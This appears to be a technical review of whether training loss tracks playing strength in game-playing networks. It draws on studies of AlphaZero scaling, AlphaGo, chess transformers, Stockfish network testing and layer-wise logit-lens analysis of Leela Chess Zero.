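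This test differs from the training loss in ways that could explain the result. Its positions come from random moves, so competent players rarely reach them. The solver's labels count only the fastest win as correct, whereas AlphaZero's training rewards slow and fast wins equally. A network that splits its probability between two winning moves therefore gets a worse loss without playing any worse. The Elo ratings also came from agents that ran 300 simulations per move, while the losses were computed from the network heads alone, without search. The result is good evidence against using an arbitrary solver-labeled test set in place of playing strength, but much weaker evidence about the loss on the networks' own training positions.

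Elo depends on how researchers divide search among the agents. In the main experiments every agent ran the same number of simulations, which gives a large network more computation per move than a small one. When Neumann and Gros instead gave all agents equal computation per move, small networks could search up to a hundred times as many positions. Strength still rose with size at first, but the largest networks no longer followed the trend, even though their weights and losses were the same as before.

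### Games without an opponent

A single-player video game has a score but no opponent, so Elo does not directly apply. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, looked for a measure of performance in such games that behaves as regularly as a language model's loss. Reinforcement learning, which trains a network on the rewards its actions bring, generally has no cross-entropy loss to use for this purpose.

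The raw score was too irregular to be a good measure of progress. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, a player gets one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going from there to 15 or 20 takes little more skill. The score therefore rises unevenly with compute because of how the game awards points, not because of how networks learn.

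Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with a measure they call intrinsic performance, which is the least compute needed to reach that score with a network of any size in the same family. Suppose that minimum is 100 units of compute for an average score of 10 points and 150 units for an average of 20. Any network that averages 20 then has an intrinsic performance of 150, even if its own training took 400. Doubling the score from 10 to 20 therefore raises intrinsic performance by only 50%.

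For the most efficient networks, intrinsic performance equals compute by definition, so a straight line there is not a discovery. The finding concerns all the other networks. Their intrinsic performance I approximately followed

I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (E₀/E)^b

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps the network has played in the game, and the other letters are fitted constants. If E is very large, the second term vanishes and only network size limits performance. If N is very large, only experience does. Researchers had already found a law of this form for language models, with test loss in place of I^(−β). It held for three video games from a benchmark called Procgen, for a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and for a simple digit-recognition task, once the researchers left out the earliest part of training.

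The conversion cannot predict a score that no network in the family has reached, because the compute required for that score is unknown. But Hilton and colleagues found two games with a measure that scales smoothly without conversion. In CoinRun, where the player either gets the coin or doesn't, the measure was the ratio of failures to successes. In Dota 2 it was TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, although the fit was worse at the highest ratings. The Dota result supports the findings from Hex and Connect Four that ratings against opponents tend to scale smoothly. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, have since adapted Elo to single-player games. In StarPilot and Craftax, their fitted laws accurately predicted the performance of training runs with up to 100 times as much compute.

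Intrinsic performance would also be a fair way to compare loss with Elo. It uses only the order in which a measure ranks the networks, so a researcher could convert both loss and Elo into compute and see where they differ. Hilton and colleagues did not have such a pair of measures.

### Transformers trained on Stockfish's evaluations

Supervised training makes the comparison easier, because every network has the same targets. Ruoss and colleagues trained chess transformers of three sizes on Stockfish's evaluations of moves from 10 million games. They published loss curves without final values, but the curves are clear enough to rank the networks.

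| Parameters | Test loss | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | highest | 2025 ± 18 | 88.9% |
| 136 million | middle | 2259 ± 16 | 94.5% |
| 270 million | lowest | 2299 ± 15 | 95.4% |

All three measures rank the networks in the same order. The first increase in size, to 15 times as many parameters, added 234 Elo points, or about 200 per tenfold increase. The second added 40 points, which is too close to the margins of error to show whether the gain per tenfold increase had changed. With only three networks, the table supports the claim that the measures move in the same direction, but it provides little evidence of how many Elo points a given reduction in loss adds.

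Playing strength moves with test loss, but not always with training loss. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 games, networks with 7 million or more parameters began to overfit, fitting the training positions at the expense of new ones. The overfitting disappeared with 100,000 games or more. Ruoss and colleagues report that puzzle accuracy correlated well with their other measures and with playing strength in these experiments, but they give no correlation coefficient.

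Move-match accuracy and Kendall's tau were measured only on smaller networks, trained on up to a million games. The networks in one set had the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers.

| Layers | Move-match accuracy | Kendall's tau | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.5% | 0.209 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 44.3% | 0.179 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 60.7% | 0.252 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 61.6% | 0.256 | 81.3% |
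| 32 | 61.2% | 0.254 | 79.5% |

The 4-layer network did worse than the 2-layer one on every measure, so the measures agree even where the trend is irregular. They also agree in the comparison of sampling methods, where sampling training positions uniformly gave much better accuracy on moves and puzzles than sampling them by frequency, and a higher tau (0.259 against 0.192). Neither comparison includes Elo.

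Puzzles are less useful for telling similar networks apart. Ruoss and colleagues trained one network with cross-entropy and another with squared error. The cross-entropy network matched Stockfish's best move more often, by 61.9% to 58.9%, but the two solved almost the same share of puzzles, 80.6% and 80.8%. These smaller experiments used 1,000 puzzles, so each puzzle score had a standard error of more than one percentage point. The move test was far larger and could detect much smaller differences.

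Networks can learn the value of each move, the value of each position, or only Stockfish's best move. When all three kinds learned from the same games, the move-value network rated 235 Elo points above the position-value network and 492 above the best-move network. But a position has about 30 legal moves, so the move-value network had about 30 times as many examples. When each network learned from 40 million examples, the move-value network rated 252 points above the best-move network and the position-value network 264 above it. The 12-point gap between them was within the margin of error. The move-value network still ranked the legal moves better, as measured by Kendall's tau, but this did not make it stronger, probably because a player needs only the best move.

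Elo depends partly on factors that the loss does not measure. The networks' failure to finish won games is partly due to the labels, which score all forced checkmates equally. The networks also receive only the current position as input, so they cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. In games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues corrected for this by setting the predicted win percentage of such a move to 50%. The Lichess ratings therefore reflect corrections that are not included in the test loss.

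### Chessformer

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives exact losses and Elo ratings for the same networks. Chessformer is a transformer design that the Leela project uses in its engine. It treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and has a component called Geometric Attention Bias (GAB), which adjusts how strongly squares influence one another according to the board position. To test GAB, the researchers trained four small networks. Two used simpler ways of representing where the squares are. Absolute encoding gives each square its own label, and relative encoding uses the distance between squares.

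All four networks trained for the same number of steps on the same collection of Leela's self-play games, learning to predict the search's choices and the game results. The researchers computed the losses on 1.4 million test positions and had each pair of networks play 200 games.

| Network | Parameters | Policy loss | Value loss | Move-match accuracy | Puzzles solved | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
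| Absolute | 3.67 million | 0.363 | 0.567 | 56.6% | 61.0% | 0 ± 18 |
| GAB, small | 2.51 million | 0.360 | 0.567 | 57.0% | 61.5% | −4 ± 18 |
| Relative | 3.67 million | 0.346 | 0.565 | 57.5% | 63.2% | 40 ± 18 |
| GAB | 4.01 million | 0.330 | 0.562 | 58.5% | 64.2% | 83 ± 18 |

Loss and Elo rank the networks in the same order except for the top two rows, where the ratings are too close to separate. A straight line fitted to the four points gives a gain of about 27 Elo for every 0.01 reduction in policy loss. Going from absolute to relative encoding lowered the policy loss by 0.017 and added 40 Elo, and going from relative encoding to the larger GAB network lowered it by 0.016 and added 43. The value loss hardly changed, which fits the way the networks seem to have chosen their moves. The computation listed for them covers only one evaluation per move, which is enough to play the top policy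 move but not to compare the values of all the moves.

These conditions favor agreement between loss and playing strength, because the networks shared the same targets, training positions and opponents, and played without search. The networks also cover a narrow range. The worst and best differ by only a tenth in policy loss and 83 Elo points in strength, so the rate of 27 Elo points per 0.01 of loss may not hold for a network many times larger.

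The Chessformer paper also shows how much the result depends on the training target. Monroe and colleagues trained other networks of the same design to predict human moves, and switching from absolute to relative encoding left their policy loss almost unchanged, at 1.418 and 1.420. Loss on human moves therefore gave no reason to prefer the encoding that was worth 40 Elo points in the networks trained on Leela's games. The researchers did not measure the playing strength of the human-move networks.

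For large networks, the paper gives Elo and puzzle scores but not losses. Playing its top policy move, a Chessformer with 191 million parameters rated 2374, compared with 2096 for an older Leela network of about the same size. The older network uses convolutions, which combine information from small neighborhoods of squares. With the full engine's search, the gap narrowed to 105 to 112 points, depending on the time allowed. The two tests used different openings and conditions, so search may not account for the whole reduction. Puzzle scores were a poor guide to strength at this level. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network solved 94.2% of the puzzles, slightly more than the Chessformer's 93.5%, but rated 75 points lower.

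Researchers nevertheless sometimes use puzzle scores in place of a rating. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes further training of a published Leela network and takes that network's starting Elo from the Chessformer paper, because the two networks have the same dimensions and both solve 93.5% of the puzzles. This argument depends mostly on the matching dimensions, since networks of different designs can have similar puzzle scores but clearly different ratings.

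### Why the two are hard to combine

In an earlier paper, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) compared three position encodings in networks of about 6 million parameters. The best encoding lowered the policy loss from 0.346 to 0.313. This reduction of 0.033 equals the difference between the worst and best networks in the Chessformer table. But they rated only the network with the best encoding, at 2105, so the gain in Elo is unknown.

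Losses from one study cannot be compared directly with ratings from another. The smallest transformer from Ruoss and colleagues has an Elo of 2025 in their paper, 2007 in the figures that Monroe and Chalmers took from an earlier version of that paper, and 2044 in the Chessformer tournament, even though all three scales are anchored with the largest transformer at 2299. This 37-point spread is nearly as large as the gain from relative encoding.

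None of these studies plots Elo directly against loss. Neumann and Gros plot each against network size, Ruoss and colleagues show loss curves and a table of ratings, and the Chessformer paper lists both in one table. A direct plot would not require training new networks, because Jones published the code, models and data from the Hex experiments, and the checkpoints already have Elo ratings. MoHex, which plays perfectly on those boards, could label a fixed set of positions for computing the missing losses.

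## When have loss and playing strength moved in opposite directions?

The best-documented case is Oware. Beyond a certain size, larger AlphaZero networks play Oware worse, even though they predict the results of many common positions better. In two earlier Go programs, AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, a network that was better at predicting moves also made a weaker player. But the Go researchers measured accuracy on human moves, which self-play networks are not trained to match.

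### AlphaGo

AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-size board. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, built it with two policy networks of the same design. They trained the first on about 30 million positions from the KGS Go server to predict strong human players' moves, and it predicted 57.0% of the moves in a held-out test set. They then copied its weights into a second network and continued training the copy through self-play, where the only goal was to win and there were no human moves to match. After each batch of games, a gradient step made the winners' moves more probable and the losers' moves less probable.

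The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the supervised network when both chose moves from their own probabilities, without search. Inside AlphaGo's tree search, however, the program played better with move probabilities from the supervised network. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a diverse range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A search can miss a good move if it considers too narrow a range.

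The researchers do not give a win rate for the comparison with search or report how well the self-play network still predicted human moves. Its cross-entropy on those moves probably rose, because self-play did not train it to predict them. The result is therefore better evidence that strength without search can be a poor guide to strength with search than it is evidence about loss.

Silver and colleagues also compared versions of the supervised network that were trained on the same targets but had different numbers of filters (pattern detectors) per layer. Some versions also averaged their results over several rotated or reflected copies of the board, which makes predictions more accurate without further training. Each version played against the 192-filter network that AlphaGo used in its matches.

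| Filters | Board copies | Accuracy on human moves | Time per evaluation | Games won without search | Games won with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 54.6% | 2.8 ms | 36% | 53% |
| 192 | 1 | 55.4% | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 1 | 55.9% | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| 256 | 2 | 56.5% | 13.9 ms | 67% | 38% |
| 256 | 4 | 56.9% | 27.6 ms | 69% | 14% |
| 256 | 8 | 57.0% | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

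Playing strength follows accuracy when the networks play without search, but with search the most accurate version won only 5% of its games. It took more than 11 times as long as the 192-filter network to evaluate a position, so its search could examine far fewer positions in the same time. The 128-filter network lost most of its games without search and won 53% with it, but the table gives no margins of error, so that small lead could be due to chance.

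AlphaGo also played worse when it relied on the evaluation method that predicted game results more accurately. It evaluated positions with a value network and with rollouts, in which a fast, simple policy plays the game to the end. On positions from human expert games, one evaluation by the value network predicted the result more accurately than the average of 100 rollouts. But with the same policy network, AlphaGo rated 2177 when it used only the value network to evaluate positions and 2416 when it used only rollouts. Using both raised the rating to 2890. Silver and colleagues consider the two methods complementary, because the value network approximates the results of strong play and the rollouts give exact scores for games between weaker players. The test positions may also have favored the value network, since a search evaluates many positions that experts would never reach.

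Silver and colleagues rejected an earlier version of the value network that had a lower training loss. They had trained that version on complete human games, where successive positions differ by one stone but share the same result. The network memorized the games, with a squared error of 0.19 on training positions and 0.37 on test positions. They then trained the network on 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game. The training error was higher, at 0.226, but the test error was only 0.234. The test errors are not strictly comparable because the test sets differ, but the gap between training and test error almost disappeared.

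### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared it with a network of the same design trained on human games from KGS, and tested both on professional games from another collection, GoKifu. Each block in the table is a group of layers, and the squared error is on a scale from 0 to 1.

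| Network | Professional moves predicted | Squared error on game results |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The 20-block self-play network predicted fewer professional moves than the human-trained network, but it was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. Its value head predicted the results of professional games better, which agrees with its greater strength. (One sentence in the paper gives the advantage in predicting results to the human-trained network, contrary to the figures in its table.)

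The self-play network was trained to match its search's choices, so its accuracy on professional moves falls wherever the search finds a better move than the professional did. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. They do not report either network's cross-entropy on the search's choices, so it is unclear which network had the lower loss on those targets. The human-trained network was also at a disadvantage in search because, to prevent overfitting, the researchers gave its value error only one hundredth of the usual weight in training.

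In a second experiment, Silver and colleagues trained four networks with the same loss function and the same targets, taken from the final 2 million games of an earlier AlphaGo Zero run. Two were residual and two had the plainer convolutional design of the earlier AlphaGo. In each pair, one had separate policy and value networks and the other had a single network with two heads. The researchers then rated all four using AlphaGo Zero's search with five seconds per move.

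Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 Elo points and reduced value error, but it lowered move accuracy slightly, so a researcher who looked only at move accuracy would have rejected it. Changing from the plain design to the residual one added more than 600 points and improved both measures.

Silver and colleagues attribute part of the gain from merging to speed. A merged network has one stack of layers where the separate version has two, so it needs roughly half the computation for each position and can search more positions in five seconds. They consider it more important that learning both tasks gave the network a common representation useful for each. A match with the same number of simulations for each network would have separated these explanations, but they do not report one. They again measured accuracy and value error on professional games. Since one measure became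 worse and the other improved, the total loss on the self-play data could have moved in either direction.

### Connect Four

In a 2024 paper, Neumann and Gros measured the value loss of AlphaZero networks of many sizes and compared changes in that loss with changes in playing strength. All the networks had three hidden layers of varying width.

In Connect Four, loss and playing strength agree across networks. Larger networks had lower value loss both on their own self-play games and on positions that a solver had labeled with the true result. Elo also rose with size, until the largest networks approached perfect play and their losses stopped improving. The 2022 test on positions from random moves gave a different result for the largest networks, perhaps because the 2024 positions came from games that the networks played during training.

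Neumann and Gros ranked the positions from most common to rarest and found that each network's value loss increases with rank, even though rarer positions are easier for a conventional search. Rarer positions tend to occur later in the game, when fewer continuations remain, and the time the solver needs to evaluate a position falls exponentially with rank.

This order matches the quantization model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 to explain how language models improve with size. In the model, a network learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful, and each skill takes up a fixed amount of capacity, so a larger network has room for more of the rare skills. However, the model predicts a sudden rise in loss at the first skill that does not fit, while the loss in Connect Four rises smoothly, probably because positions share features and are not separate skills.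 The model's formula for loss against size also requires a Zipf exponent above 1, but the exponents in these games are mostly below 1.

Learning common positions first does little harm in Connect Four, because the network's evaluations matter most in the openings. A wrong value in a rare late position matters less, because the search can often work out the result.

### Oware and Checkers

In Oware and Checkers, Elo rises steadily with network size up to a point and then falls, a pattern called inverse scaling. Neumann and Gros trained another set of Oware networks with different settings, and these reached higher ratings than the first set had at its peak, so perfect play does not explain the fall. The network size at which Elo peaks therefore seems to depend on the training settings as well as the game.

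Neumann and Gros propose an explanation that starts with the games' rules. In Oware, players sow seeds around 12 pits, starting with four in each, and capture seeds as they go. In Checkers, they capture the opponent's pieces. The number of possible positions grows as the game moves away from its starting position, then shrinks as the board empties. Two opposing kings can stand on a Checkers board in only 992 ways, and three seeds can lie in Oware's pits in at most 1,728. Most games end in one of these small groups of positions, so some endings occur about as often as openings.

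Connect Four and Pentago have no such contraction, because players only add pieces and a full board can be arranged in a huge number of ways. Go games also end with many stones on the board, and checkmate in chess can come while many pieces remain, so this explanation is no reason to expect the same decline in chess or Go.

In Oware, the 100 most common positions are all openings. Late positions begin to dominate at about the 164th and soon make up more than 80% of the list. There, the value loss of all but the largest networks jumps by up to a factor of ten, although late positions should be much easier to evaluate by search. The largest networks have a smooth loss curve because they fit the late positions well, but their loss on the openings is higher than that of smaller networks.

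Neumann and Gros then measured the loss separately on early and late positions, using games from late in training, when the quality of play was high and fairly constant. As networks grow, the loss falls on late positions but rises on early ones, so smaller networks model the openings better. This trade is bad for playing strength. Few moves are possible near the end of an Oware game, and even a search without guidance from the network could find the best one, whereas in the opening the search depends heavily on the value head.

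The largest Oware network shows the same conflict during training. Its average value loss and its loss on late positions improve steadily, but its loss on early positions falls at first, then stops improving and finally rises. A researcher who tracked only the average would miss that the network was getting worse at openings.

These results are evidence of a conflict between average value loss and playing strength, but they do not measure it directly. The Elo curve compares finished networks of different sizes, whereas the improving average loss comes from a single network over time, with no matching Elo curve. The losses also leave out the policy term. A loss computed only on openings would have matched the change in playing strength, because the largest networks do worse both on that loss and in play.

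### Why might large networks forget openings?

The quantization model explains why a large network learns more of the late positions, but not why it should lose what it learned about openings. Neumann and Gros suggest that the cause is the change in training targets during self-play. Their proposed mechanism rests on three assumptions:

- A network learns positions in order of frequency, and its size limits how many it can fit.
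- As play improves, the usual results of early positions change, but those of late positions hardly do.
- Changing targets reduce the network's capacity to learn, because some of its neurons become dormant and stop contributing to the output.

The third assumption comes from Sokar and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that changing the labels during training can make neurons go dormant. Neumann and Gros do not report a count of dormant neurons in their Oware networks.

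Suppose 150 openings are each more common than any late position, and a small network can fit 150 positions while a large one can fit 10,000. Better play then changes the results of all the openings at once. The small network's predictions are now wrong for nearly every position it has learned, so its loss is high, and training makes it relearn the openings. The large network still predicts thousands of late positions correctly. Because some of its neurons have gone dormant, it could relearn the openings only by losing accuracy on some late positions, which would raise its loss. It can remain stuck at a local minimum, where no small change to its weights lowers the loss.

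In real training the results change gradually, which fits the slow rise in the largest network's early-game loss. But openings matter more to the loss than their share of distinct positions suggests, because training samples common positions more often. If frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, the 150 most common of 10,000 positions account for 57% of all occurrences. With an exponent of 0.8, they account for about a third. Errors on the openings should therefore strongly influence the weight updates. For the mechanism to work, the loss of capacity or the local minimum must be severe enough to keep those updates from correcting the errors.

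The most serious difficulty for the account is that removing all late positions from the training data does not eliminate inverse scaling in Oware. Neumann and Gros suggest that what the large networks overfit may correspond only partly to late positions, since a skill can apply at several stages of a game. Removing the positions could also do harm, because the search would still use the value head to evaluate late positions, which it had never trained on.

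The main analysis omits positions that appeared only once, which make up most of the positions in training, because their individual frequencies cannot be measured reliably. When Neumann and Gros counted positions by the difference in captured pieces, leaving out these rare positions changed the distribution considerably. The evidence is also weaker for Checkers than for Oware, because the change from early to late positions is more gradual in Checkers and locating it precisely would take a very large number of games.

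Inverse scaling also occurs in language models, sometimes because a larger model learns an easier task that resembles the intended one and performs it instead. Neumann and Gros doubt that this explains inverse scaling in Oware, because opening and endgame positions look so different. They think the two interact indirectly, through forgetting.

### How do engine developers choose networks?

Developers who want a stronger engine usually choose between networks by playing matches. Every 1,000 training steps, AlphaGo Zero's newest network played a 400-game match, with 1,600 simulations per move, and had to win more than 55% of the games to pass. For two equally strong networks, the standard error of the score would be 2.5 percentage points, so the threshold is two standard errors above an even result.

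Stockfish's developers do something similar with NNUE, the small network that evaluates positions in the engine's search. The documentation for their training software describes a script that can run during training, converting each new checkpoint into a playable network, running matches between the networks and ranking the results. The developers then test promising networks on Fishtest, a shared system that can use tens of thousands of processor cores. When the project adopted neural evaluation, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reported a gain of more than 80 Elo points over the old hand-built evaluation in a test of 60,000 games.

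Later improvements have been much smaller. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0642* (2026) records tests of a new main network in May 2026. At a short time limit, the network won 8,549 games, lost 8,231 and drew 15,220, a gain of about 3.5 Elo points. At a longer one, it won 38,739, lost 38,186 and drew 72,721, a gain of about 1.3 points. Fishtest keeps adding games until the results favor one of two hypotheses about the size of the gain by about 19 to 1. The published relations between loss and Elo are far too imprecise to predict a gain of one or two points.

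Stockfish's development also gives more specific reasons to prefer matches:

- *The loss function can change.* For one earlier network, the developers used new data and a modified loss function. Its loss values were therefore not comparable with its predecessor's, but it could still qualify through 135,008 short games and 28,864 longer ones, as Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-3c0054ea9860.nnu* records.
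- *Accuracy can cost speed.* According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), a network adopted in August 2026 was slightly slower than the previous one, but its better evaluations outweighed the delay at very long time limits.
- *The engine may not use the exact weights from training.* Training works with precise decimal numbers, while the engine rounds them to small integers for speed. Linscott, in *Pytorch NNUE training*, recommended simulating the rounding during training, so that the loss takes it into account.
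- *Developers can adjust weights without using the loss.* Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240820-1859* (2024) describes a method that changes many numbers in the network slightly, plays games, and keeps moving them in the direction that scores better. One run adjusted 437 biases (constants added inside the network) and another adjusted 208 weights. Both resulting networks passed at a short time limit and were neutral or slightly better at a longer one.

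None of these records shows a network with a higher loss winning a match against one with a lower loss, but developers do discuss such cases. In the 2023 forum thread *NN Accuracy Against Own Training Data*, Laight asked how closely chess networks fit their training positions. Dietrich Kappe replied that removing positions with checks or captures often makes the loss worse and the Elo better. He gave no measurements, and removing positions changes the average loss even if the network stays the same.

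Strength can also fall between checkpoints of the same run. In March 2024, SPCC's *Lc0 or other GPU-Neural Nets versus Stockfish 15.1 testing* rated a late checkpoint of a large Leela network below an earlier one, after 1,000 games with each. The margin of error for that many games is about 15 Elo points, so a small decline could be chance. The test did not include the checkpoints' losses.

### Equal loss and unequal ability in language models

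Language models allow more direct comparisons, usually between the loss from pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) and performance on later tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that models with the same pretraining loss can differ in ability. Performance tended to keep improving after the loss had leveled off, larger models did better than smaller ones with equal loss, and standard training produced better models than a deliberately adversarial method. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports an actual reversal in a model with about a billion parameters. Increasing the penalty on large weights from 0.1 to 0.3 raised the validation loss from 2.609 to 2.621, and increasing it to 1.0 raised the loss to 2.706, but the models did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning (further training for a particular use).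 *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) examined models that were trained further on a new language. Leaving out English text did not affect the loss on held-out text, but it severely damaged the models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions. The loss on the answers to Basque questions, however, rose sharply just as that ability fell. Differences in loss can also disappear in later tasks. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) found clear differences in pretraining loss between small models, but after full fine-tuning their scores on GLUE, a test of language understanding, ranged only from 50.0 to 53.1. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so such scores partly measure how well a model can learn something new, whereas an Elo rating measures how well a game network plays with the weights it already has.

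## Can playing strength replace loss when comparing the layers of one network?

Playing strength can reveal a large improvement from one layer to another, but it cannot show that loss falls at every layer. Comparing layers avoids some of the problems of comparing separate networks, because the layers share training targets and can be tested against the same opponents. But training computes no loss for the middle layers, and the usual method of reading moves from them is also flawed.

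### Iterative inference

Iterative inference is the hypothesis that each layer of a residual network refines the same prediction and so lowers the loss step by step. Jastrzębski and co-authors developed it for image classifiers in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2018). Let h be the running total that reaches a layer, F(h) the correction that the layer adds, and L(h) the loss that would result if the output head read the total at that point. When the correction is small,

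L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h

The gradient ∂L/∂h gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number in h increases. The dot product multiplies each number in the correction by the matching number in the gradient and adds the results. If the gradient is (0.2, −0.1) and the correction is (−0.5, 0.4), the sum is −0.14, so the layer lowers the loss by about 0.14. Training therefore encourages corrections that point against the gradient. In image networks, Jastrzębski and co-authors found this kind of refinement mostly in the later layers, while the first layers mostly built new features.

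The hypothesis combines two claims, that each layer lowers the loss and that the layers refine a single prediction. The first could be true without the second, because a network could lower its loss at every layer by repeatedly dropping its leading move for a better one. The approximation also fails for large corrections, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular layer lowers the loss.

### How the logit lens reads a layer

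To test the hypothesis on a game network, a researcher needs move probabilities from the middle layers. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020, obtains them without any further training. In most modern transformers it takes three steps:

1. Run the network on a position and save the residual stream after the chosen layer.
2. Apply the normalization that the network normally applies just before its output head.
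3. Pass the result through the output head, and convert the scores into probabilities.

Normalization keeps the numbers in the stream on a steady scale. It subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. Most modern transformers normalize only the copy of the stream that each sublayer reads, so the stream itself is a plain sum. Leela Chess Zero instead normalizes the stream itself, twice in every layer:

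h′ = Norm(αh + attention(h))

h″ = Norm(αh′ + feedforward(h′))

The attention sublayer moves information between squares, and the feed-forward sublayer processes each square separately. The constant α, about 2.34 in this network, gives the existing stream more weight than the new correction. The output head was trained on streams that had gone through all 30 normalizations in the network's 15 layers. A stream taken from the middle has not gone through the later normalizations, so its values have the wrong scales for the head.

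Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the lens to this design in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a later version of *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They run the network normally up to the chosen layer, then set the output of every later sublayer to zero. The later normalizations still recompute the mean and standard deviation from the stream they receive and apply their learned scales, but not their biases. Layers are numbered from 0, so a stream taken after layer 5 goes through 18 more normalizations. The policy head then gives a probability for each legal move.

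Whether to remove the biases is a judgment call, because a bias may convert the stream into the format that later layers use or favor certain moves. Keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The policy head keeps its own biases in either case.

### Playing strength at each layer

The first version of the paper, from August 2025, used playing strength as a proxy for loss reduction. The rationale was that training teaches the network to imitate the search, which is a stronger player, so a layer that imitates the search more closely should also play better.

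To measure strength, Sandmann and colleagues treated each of the 16 layer-wise policies as a separate player. One policy came from the input to the first layer and one from each of the 15 layers, the last being the full network. A separate Leela policy network with a fixed rating of 2292 anchored the scale. Every pair of players played 400 games, using each of 200 standard openings twice with the colors swapped. All players chose their most probable move, without search.

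Games ended once Stockfish's evaluation exceeded 1,300 centipawns, a lead of 13 pawns. A player that reached an overwhelming position therefore won even if it would have failed to give checkmate. The ratings measure the ability to reach a winning position more than the ability to finish the game.

In a second tournament, the layer-wise policies picked moves at random according to their probabilities, and each pair played 2,000 games. The anchor still played its top move and won almost every game, so only the differences between ratings in this tournament's column are meaningful. The last column gives ratings from Lichess games at rapid time controls.

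| Policy read from | Elo, top move | Elo, sampled moves | Lichess rapid rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 46 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 387 | 617 |
| Layer 1 | 655 | 391 | 569 |
| Layer 2 | 730 | 469 | 669 |
| Layer 3 | 832 | 585 | 789 |
| Layer 4 | 908 | 718 | 791 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 810 | 871 |
| Layer 6 | 997 | 799 | 907 |
| Layer 7 | 1028 | 816 | 954 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 | 813 | 954 |
| Layer 9 | 1055 | 851 | 985 |
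| Layer 10 | 1082 | 872 | 1008 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 876 | 1072 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1065 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1119 | 1637 |
| Full network | 2268 | 1367 | 2237 |

Sandmann and colleagues divide the layers into three phases. In the top-move tournament, strength rises by 642 points from the input to layer 5, about 107 per layer. It rises by only 124 points over the next six layers, about 21 per layer. The last three layers add 1,151 points, about 384 per layer. The final layer alone adds 598, so the full network should score about 97% against the policy read from layer 13.

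Every layer has a higher top-move rating than the one before, but some of the differences are too small to trust. Layers 5 and 6 differ by 4 points and layers 7 and 8 by 2, while the margins of error for these layers are about 10 points. When moves are sampled, the earlier layer in each pair rates higher. Layer 5 also rated one point above layer 6 in the first version of the paper, which had half as many games per player. The ratings are good evidence that play improves slowly across the middle phase as a whole, but not that it improves at every layer.

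Sandmann and colleagues tested the pattern against outside opponents by running each layer-wise policy as a bot on Lichess. The bots sampled their first five moves of each game and played the top move after that. By October 28, 2026, they had played between 959 and 2,190 games each. Their ratings rise sharply at layer 12 at all three time controls, from 1159 to 1399 in bullet (the fastest), from 946 to 1205 in blitz and from 1072 to 1324 in rapid.

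The Lichess ratings are less precise than the tournament's, with margins of 45 points, and they don't rise at every layer. In blitz, for instance, layer 10 rated 92 points below layer 9. Lichess allowed the bots to play only other bots, and few of those were weak, so the early layers played the same opponents repeatedly. The bots also tended to repeat games after the opening. These games support the broad division into phases, especially the late jump, but they can't establish small differences between layers.

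### Does stronger play mean lower loss?

Stronger play doesn't always mean lower loss, though using strength as a proxy assumes it does. The argument for the proxy supports only the opposite inference, that a policy with low loss should play well because it matches the search. Suppose the search splits its visits among three moves 70%, 20% and 10%, and the first move is the best. Three invented layers give the moves these probabilities.

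| | Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Top move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 34%, 33%, 33% | 1.09 | best move |
| Layer B | 40%, 42%, 18% | 0.99 | second-best move |
| Layer C | 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.40 | best move |

Layer B has the lowest loss, but when each layer plays its top choice, only B misses the best move. With sampled moves, C plays best, followed by B and then A. C has the highest loss because it gives almost no probability to moves that received 30% of the search's visits. Both tests of strength rank these layers differently from the loss. Such effects may partly cancel out over many positions, but the effect of a consistent difference in confidence between layers would remain.

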